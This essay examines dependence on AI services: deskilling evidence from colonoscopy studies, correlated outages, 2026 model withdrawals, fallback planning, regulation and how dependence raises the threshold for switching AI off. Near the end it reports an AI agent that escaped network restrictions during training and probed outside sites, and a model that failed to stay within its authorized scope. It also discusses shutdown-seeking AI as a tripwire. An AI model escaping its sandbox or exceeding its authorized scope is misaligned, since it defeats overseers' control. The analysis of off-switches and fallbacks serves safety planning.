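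*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a randomized experiment, participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answer questions about it without AI. The researchers found no evidence that using AI in the first task did any harm, and some of its benefit carried over, particularly for less educated participants. But because the questions were about the same problem, participants who had used AI may have been remembering its answers. A new problem would have been a better test of what they could do alone.

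### The colonoscopy dispute

The most discussed evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was on.

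Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If AI caused it, these doctors were like the office that falls below 60 cases a day.

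Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that if AI support suddenly becomes unavailable, for instance after a cyberattack, health professionals who are used to it may do worse than they did before they began using it.

Critics doubt that AI was the cause. In the same collection of reactions, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also thinks three months is a very short time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether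 they were hurrying.

Only some of the differences between patients support the critics. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and that should have raised it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 percent lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20 percent is almost the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. Doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before the AI arrived and 0.063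 after.

Others accept that the doctors' behavior changed but don't think they lost a skill. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need without the AI. If the AI stopped, patients would at first be equally badly off under either explanation, but doctors could probably redirect their attention faster than they could relearn a skill.

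In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Brainrot* claims more than they do when it cites the study as showing that AI substantially reduced doctors' abilities. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

### Skills that return and skills that nobody learns

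A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after AI is gone for good. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

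| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to work without AI.

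If so, the Polish result is closer to what patients would face on the first day of a sudden stop, and the Norwegian result to what they would face some months later. Even a temporary drop would matter a great deal in work that can't wait.

The Norwegian trial isn't conclusive either. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it enough for their own skills to decline.

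All 13 doctors had also performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Bainbridge raised a different worry, about people who never learn to do the work by hand. She wrote that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

An office can lose much of its ability to work without AI even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI and can do a third as much without it as the people who left. The number of cases the office could handle without AI falls from 60 a day to about 33 after five years and 24 after ten. If the AI then stopped for good, the office would have few people left who could teach the others to work without it.

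New staff can train with AI without ending up less skilled. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. Only six doctors took part, so the result is tentative, but trainees could plausibly learn what to look for from a tool that points out growths. These trainees still handled the camera and examined the bowel themselves, and an AI that took over the whole examination would give them much less to practice.

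Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their human operators, because people so rarely have to step in. An AI that wants to shut down would be such a system for as long as a barrier prevented it from doing so.

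## How separate AI services fail together

An office whose staff can no longer do the work by hand can still pay a second AI company for a fallback service. The protection this gives depends on whether the two services fail at different times. Competing services may run in the same data center, depend on the same network or use the same model. When one goes down, its users may also switch to the other and overload it.

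### What a second provider is worth

Suppose two services are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are *independent*, meaning that each service is equally likely to be down whether or not the other is, both are down at the same time 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a shared cause, perhaps a faulty power supply at a data center that both companies use, stops both services 0.5 percent of the time. This is a common-cause failure. Each service is still down 1 percent of the time in total, so its own faults stop it for about 0.503 percent of the remaining time. Both are then down

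0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00503² ≈ 0.005025

of the time, or 44 hours a year, which is about fifty times as long as before. A third service hardly helps if the same cause stops it too:

| Services the office pays for | Yearly time with no service, if failures are independent | Yearly time with no service, with the shared cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 44.0 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 43.8 hours |

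Even with the shared cause, a second service halves the time the office spends without AI, so it may still be worth paying for. But the office can't tell from each company's reliability record which column applies to it, because every service is down for 88 hours a year in both columns.

### What competing services share

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), a competitor that makes the chatbot Grok and runs the Colossus data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the rent is $1.25 billion a month, and the owner had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. An office that uses Claude and Grok as backups for each other might not know that both run partly on one company's data centers.

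Services also depend on cloud and network companies that their users never deal with. On July 23, 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had errors for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defenses against floods of malicious traffic disrupted it again. Four days earlier, cloud maintenance had reduced capacity in one region. OpenAI restored service within an hour by sending traffic to other regions, which works only if those regions are healthy and have spare capacity.

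Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the internet-measurement company Ookla, says that businesses using AI take on the risks of both the cloud company and the AI company. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), which quotes him, adds that a failed request looks much the same to the user whether the fault is in the login service, the cloud or the software that directs requests to models.

Two products can also use the same model. The coding tool Cursor relies on models from several companies, including Claude and Grok, which both failed on September 3, 2026. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor had problems that day too and blamed those failures. A programmer who kept Cursor as a fallback for Claude would have had trouble with both.

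Even services that share no equipment or models can fail together if their users move from one to another. Suppose three services each run at 70 percent of capacity. If one stops and its users divide evenly between the other two, each rises to 105 percent of capacity and starts to refuse requests. Users who retry add to the load. In general, *n* equally busy services can absorb the loss of one only if each was running at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity, which is 50 percent for two services, 67 percent for three and 75 percent for four.

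Having more services helps only if the displaced users spread out among them. If they all choose the same alternative, demand on it reaches 140 percent of its capacity, however many others there are. OpenAI had a similar problem within its own systems on July 14, 2026, when it accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a part of its available capacity. For about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change, some users couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in.

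There is less evidence of overload spreading between companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that people turned to Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during an earlier ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures.

### The outage of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. AI outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduce the Anthropic and OpenAI status logs. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives those for Grok. Together they produce this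 sequence:

| Pacific Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:26 a.m. | Anthropic reports errors in several of its most capable models |
| About 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error at OpenAI begins to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix for the routing error |
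| 8:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have errors |
| 9:16 | The errors in Claude end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 10:00 | Grok is back |

SpaceXAI confirmed that an outage at its "Memphis compute center" had affected Grok. It apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and didn't explain what had caused the outage. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and gave no details. OpenAI blamed the routing error, and its status page later showed another period of errors, according to Xinhua.

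The Memphis failure probably affected Claude too. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologized to partners. But this evidence is circumstantial, because SpaceXAI didn't say which of its data centers near Memphis had failed, and Anthropic also uses hardware from other suppliers. Most Claude models recovered more than an hour before Grok did, perhaps because Anthropic had moved them to other hardware, though it didn't say that it had.

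The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, drawing on WIRED's reporting, concluded in *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* that the data center failure in Memphis could explain the problems with Grok and Claude but not those with ChatGPT. It found no proof that the outages were linked and didn't rule out coincidence.

Some people suspected a fault at a cloud or network company that all three might use. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told reporters that its services were working normally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also reported no cloud downtime that day, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Much of the coverage blamed a Microsoft Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history.

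ITPro also reports that some users on X suggested people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. But the surge may have been too small. Notebookcheck reports that the outage-tracking site Downdetector had, at their peaks, more than 35,000 US reports about ChatGPT, about 1,400 about Claude and about 1,200 about Grok. If reports are even roughly proportional to users, moving everyone from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT would have raised its load by only about 7 percent. An overload is still possible, because users running automated coding work can put far more load on a service than the same number of ordinary users.

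Google's Gemini also complicates the overload theory, since displaced users could have gone there too. User reports spiked, but Google never declared an outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention a surge in demand. A surge could still have exposed a routing fault, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

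### Whether it could have been coincidence

On September 4, OpenAI's status page listed 99.64 percent availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic's listed 99.4 percent for claude.ai, which Notebookcheck converts to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the failures were independent, both services would be down together for roughly 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On September 3, the two companies' logged incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, as much as chance would produce in about seven years.

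This calculation understates the chance of coincidence, because partial outages can have little effect on availability figures. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. If they lasted two hours on average, a three-hour incident at Anthropic would have about a one-in-six chance of overlapping with at least one by coincidence.

Many of the listed incidents were probably much smaller than the one on September 3, which led to more Downdetector reports for ChatGPT than any other outage in over a year. The chance of a large ChatGPT outage coinciding with a Claude outage is therefore lower than one in six. The overlap is a good reason to look for a link between OpenAI and the other two, but it doesn't show what the link might be.

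Customers need to know what caused the failure to judge whether a second provider would protect them next time. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clearly established cause, businesses can't tell how concentrated their dependence is or how likely the failure is to recur.

### Counting the outages

According to Ookla figures reported by Broadband Breakfast, leading AI services had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts as a major disruption if US users send Downdetector more than ten times the service's normal daily number of reports. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

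The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the services became eight times less reliable. As more people use a service at work, the same fault can produce more complaints. If the normal level is a long-term average, it will lag behind the growth of a fast-growing service, and later days will pass the threshold more easily.

The threshold also makes services hard to compare. If one service normally gets 50 reports a day and another gets 2,000, the first is counted as having a major disruption at just over 500 reports, and the second only above 20,000. This may explain part of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Users can also blame the wrong company, and some of the roughly 500 reports about Gemini on September 3 may have come from people who had read that AI services were down.

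The total of 51 also doesn't show how often services failed together, which matters to an office that wants a fallback. It is the sum of the four services' figures, so a day on which two of them failed counts twice. If Claude's 39 failure days and Gemini's seven had fallen at random over the quarter, both services would have failed on about three of the same days.

The companies' own figures avoid the issues with user reports but have other problems. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the availability of its API, the connection other companies' software uses, at about 99.05 percent for the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute calls this level, roughly 20 hours of disruption, substandard for business use. By early September, Anthropic's figure was 99.5 percent, or about 11 hours of disruption.

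A company's reported availability depends heavily on how it counts partial outages. OpenAI's four incidents on July 14, 19 and 23 and September 3 lasted more than ten hours in total, yet its availability figure for ChatGPT implies only about eight hours of downtime in 90 days. The figure must therefore give less weight to outages that affect only some users. OpenAI also reported 100 percent availability for Codex over the same period, a figure of little use to an office whose requests failed, as some Codex requests did on three of those four days by OpenAI's own account.

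### Outages compared with self-shutdown

No AI system chose to stop in any of these incidents, and every service came back within hours. On September 3 an office could put its cases aside until the afternoon, so the outage provides little evidence about how the office would cope with weeks without AI. Engineers could also repair the fault and bring back the same models, whereas an AI that aims at its own shutdown may stop again after every restart.

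To guard against self-shutdown, an office would have to check whether its providers use the same model. A power failure at one data center can stop two unrelated models, but a self-shutdown is more likely to spread between copies of the same model. Two products with separate data centers could protect the office well against ordinary outages, but both could still shut down at once if they were built on the same model.

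Displaced users could cause trouble in either case, but the overload would last much longer if the service never returned. In the example with three services, the remaining two would face demand at 105 percent of their capacity every day. A self-shutdown would at least leave the chips working, unless the AI destroyed them, so the remaining companies might rent them to run their own models, though this could be slow. Constantin reports that the owner of Colossus 1 ran into data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect that data center to its others.

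## Preparing for the loss of an AI system

How an office should prepare for losing its AI depends on how long the AI will be gone and what else stops with it. The loss might be an outage of a few hours, like the one on September 3, or a withdrawal of several weeks, in which a company or a government takes away a working model. The AI might also stop permanently, and similar systems might stop with it, for instance if every copy of a shutdown-seeking model found the same way to shut itself down. No AI has yet caused a permanent stop of that kind, so the evidence comes from shorter losses, including two deliberate ones in 2026.

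### The withdrawals of 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected cybersecurity partners. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Americans lost access too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

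Fable was gone for 19 days. Some US organizations got Mythos back after government approval on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterward, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so users could switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. Anthropic gave no figures on what users did. Three days is too short for anyone to lose a skill or get rid of a fallback, so the suspension mostly took away a gain users had only just received. When the model returned, a new safety filter sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable had become worse. Anthropic now sells a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on its own platform and through all three cloud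 companies.

On September 20, an AI agent got around network restrictions during a training exercise and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use." *Inference* means running a trained model, so the pause could have included customers' use. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on October 1.

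Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model on sale, and OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol during the pause, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Hits Pause* (2026). The people who lost access were OpenAI's own staff. Customers were also waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI canceled the model's October release because it didn't stay within its authorized scope reliably enough in tests.

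OpenAI's staff still used some AI during the pause. They had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and before training resumed they fixed the flaws the agents found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

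### Fallbacks that are themselves AI

A second provider protects an office against an outage if it uses different data centers and networks from the first. To protect against the withdrawal of a model, it must also offer a different model. In June, an office that bought Fable from Anthropic and kept Amazon's cloud as its fallback would have lost access to Fable through both.

The second provider also needs room for new users. OpenAI had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023, but in September it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). An office that waits until its first provider fails may find that no other provider can take it on, so it has to pay in advance for access it seldom uses.

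Whether a second service is worth keeping ready depends on how much work the staff can do unaided. Suppose the office that handles 100 cases a day with AI could handle 90 with the second service, and that keeping it ready costs the value of 250 cases a year. If the staff can handle 60 cases a day unaided, the second service saves 30 a day, or 450 over a withdrawal of fifteen working days. It pays for itself if such withdrawals happen at least once every 22 months or so. If the staff can handle only 20 a day, it saves 1,050 cases and pays for itself even if withdrawals are four years apart.

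An office can also run a model on its own computers. A local model keeps working when the provider's data center fails or the provider withdraws its service. The office has to buy hardware and employ someone to maintain it, and the model will often be weaker than the best ones on sale.

Neither a local copy nor a second company's model is a dependable fallback if similar AI systems stop permanently. A local copy of a shutdown-seeking model has the same goal of being shut down. A second company's model may also stop if it has that goal and the same kind of barrier to reaching it, because one published discovery could let both models get past the barrier. A model without a shutdown goal should keep running, but many other displaced users would want to use it too.

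Local copies of a powerful model also create a safety problem. Anthropic could disable Fable for everyone because users reached it through Anthropic or a few cloud companies. If thousands of offices had held their own copies, the government would have had to find each one. An office that wants a local fallback would be better off with a weaker model whose dangers people already understand.

### Fallbacks that rely on people

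Staff who regularly work without AI can take over when the system stops, whatever the cause. Suppose the office works without AI one day in ten and handles 60 cases on those days instead of 100. Over a year of 250 working days, it handles 1,000 fewer cases. If the practice keeps the staff's unaided output at 60 cases a day instead of letting it fall to 20, the office handles 600 more cases during a withdrawal of fifteen working days. In a permanent stop, the practice prevents the loss of the 2,000 cases that the office would otherwise fail to handle while its staff relearned the work.

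For routine office work, that isn't worthwhile unless long stops are common. One practice day a month would cost less than half as much, but nobody knows how much practice people need to keep a skill like this. The colonoscopy studies measured what happened after doctors used AI, not how often they would have to work without it to keep their skills. Practice also doesn't help when the work has grown beyond what people can do. If an AI runs a power grid in a way that no human team could, keeping the old operators in training won't prevent blackouts when the AI stops.

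Rehearsed switch-offs test whether a fallback works. They can reveal that the only person who knows the old procedure has retired, or that the password for the second provider has expired. But staff can put off difficult work during a one-hour rehearsal, and they couldn't do that during a three-week outage. The second provider also performs better in a rehearsal than it would in a real outage, when other customers would be switching to it too.

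If the AI seeks shutdown, the office should block its own access to the AI during a rehearsal and leave it running. This tests the staff equally well without giving the AI a shutdown it hasn't earned.

The office can also limit what depends on any one system. A hospital might let AI suggest drug doses but require that pharmacists be able to process every order without it. This protects patients in all three cases, even if the AI never returns. It also slows the hospital's daily work somewhat, and after several years without losing the AI, managers may notice only the lost speed. The hospital may also depend on AI indirectly. If its drug supplier plans deliveries with the same AI, the hospital could run out of drugs even though its pharmacists can work without the AI.

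### Notice before a withdrawal

Notice gives people time to rebuild a fallback while the AI still works. In its published policy, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice, or about 43 working days, before it retires a publicly released model. Suppose the office's staff would need 100 working days to bring their unaided output back from 20 cases a day to 60. If they can relearn at that rate while the AI keeps up with the cases, they will be able to handle about 37 a day when it stops. Their total shortfall would then be about 650 cases, compared with 2,000 with no notice. Withdrawing the AI from one department at a time would also help, because the other departments could prepare for the problems seen in the first.

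In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't oblige Anthropic to offer it to customers.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

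These commitments cover retirements that a company plans. They didn't help in June, when the government's order took effect immediately, and they wouldn't help if an AI shut itself down.

| Measure | Outage of hours | Withdrawal of weeks | Permanent stop of similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Works if its infrastructure is separate | Works if it has a different model and spare capacity | Fails if its model can stop in the same way |
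| Local model | Works | Works, often less well | Fails if it is the same model or a similar one |
| Staff who keep practicing | Helps with urgent work | Works at lower output | Works if people can still do the job |
| Rehearsed switch-offs | Reveal missing fallbacks | Reveal less unless they are long | Help only if they remove every AI system |
| Limits on use | Protect essential functions | Protect essential functions | Protect essential functions |
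| Notice | Doesn't help | Helps if the withdrawal is planned | Doesn't help if the AI stops itself |

The measures that work best when an AI system stops permanently rely on people, and they are also the ones that impose a burden every working day. This gives designers another reason to follow Conitzer's advice and use barriers that an AI either passes immediately or never passes.

### What the law already requires

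The most detailed rules apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses. Article 28 requires these companies to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the company or its services. They must identify alternatives, test their exit plans, and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business. Article 30 requires contracts for these functions to include a "mandatory adequate transition period" in which the supplier continues the service. Under Article 11, all but the smallest companies must test their continuity plans at least once a year.

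The act's definition of technology services is broad enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet, though the act doesn't single out AI. It also allows EU supervisors to oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

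The UK's regime for critical third parties puts duties on the suppliers themselves. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must rehearse its response to serious incidents and plan for an orderly end or transfer of its services. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers, but the recommendation isn't binding.

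Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires larger organizations in sectors such as health, energy and drinking water to plan for business continuity, including backups and crisis management. These requirements are more general than those for finance, and they do not include a comparable duty to plan how to leave each important supplier.

These rules work well for outages and planned withdrawals. They work less well if similar systems all stop permanently, because a bank can meet a duty to identify an alternative by naming a second AI company whose model would also stop. A contract's transition period also helps little if the supplier can't make its own model run.

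### When preparation costs too much

Many AI services are easy to do without, as Italian programmers soon found during the ChatGPT ban of 2023. An office with a coffee robot doesn't need a second one as a backup if it has a working kettle.

Ordinary outages justify little spending. Anthropic reported 99.5 percent availability in early September. At that rate, an office that gains 40 cases a day from AI loses about 50 cases a year to outages, and its staff can probably catch up on most of them later. A second provider that costs as much as 250 cases is a waste of money if outages are the only concern. Fallbacks also need maintenance, and an office may do better to spend the money making its main system more reliable.

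This argument is convincing for work that can wait but much less so for a hospital or a water company, where a few hours without the service can do permanent harm. It is also weaker for society as a whole. Each office can reasonably plan to hire temporary staff if its AI stops, but the plan fails if thousands of offices need the same people in the same week.

### How dependence weakens the off-switch

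Preparation has another benefit, which no single office would count. It makes people more willing to switch off an AI that may be dangerous. Suppose a dangerous AI would do 1,000 units of harm if people left it on, and that switching off a safe one would gain them nothing. They should stop it when

probability of danger × 1,000 > loss from stopping it

If the loss from shutting down the AI grows by one unit for each month of use, it is 1 unit after the first month, and people should stop the AI once the probability of danger passes 0.1 percent. After three years the loss is 36 units, and they should wait until the probability passes 3.6 percent. The off button still works as well, but people now have good reason to accept a much higher probability of danger before they press it. Fallbacks that cut the loss to 6 units would lower the threshold to 0.6 percent.

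Tolerating more danger may be right, because the people who would lose their medicine matter too. But the company that decides whether to stop the AI may not bear all the harm of leaving it running. If the company bears the full 36-unit loss from a stop but only a tenth of the damage from a dangerous AI, it will wait until the probability of danger passes 36 percent. Better fallbacks among its customers would lower that threshold and make everyone safer. Each customer gets only a small part of this benefit, so customers will tend to prepare too little, which is a good argument for requiring preparation by law.

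In 2026 the decisions to stop came before people depended much on the systems. Fable had been on sale for three days, OpenAI's paused training runs had no customers, and GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released. So we can't infer from these cases how willing people would be to switch off an AI that hospitals had used for years.

There are already small signs of the pressure to expect against withdrawing a widely used model. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it argued mainly that the danger was minor, but it also pointed out that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." In July it planned to stop including Fable in ordinary subscriptions, but postponed the change by several days after a backlash from users, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). That dispute was about price and capacity, but users could resist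 a safety-related withdrawal in the same way.

Companies can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance when to stop. OpenAI says that under its monitoring rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default, so nobody has to win an argument about costs first, but staff still have to follow the rule promptly. On September 20, the automatic safety switch failed, and OpenAI's staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, NDTV Profit reports.

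A pause is also much less disruptive than a permanent stop, and it may be all that safety requires at first. OpenAI needed 11 days to find and fix the flaws in its restrictions. If customers could manage without their AI for a few weeks, such pauses would be practical even for widely used models, and preparing for them is far easier than preparing to lose AI forever.

Fallbacks would also help preserve the tripwire in an AI that weighs the value of being off against the loss its shutdown would cause people, by keeping that loss too small to outweigh the value. But people who feel safer with fallbacks may give the AI more essential work, and the loss could grow again.
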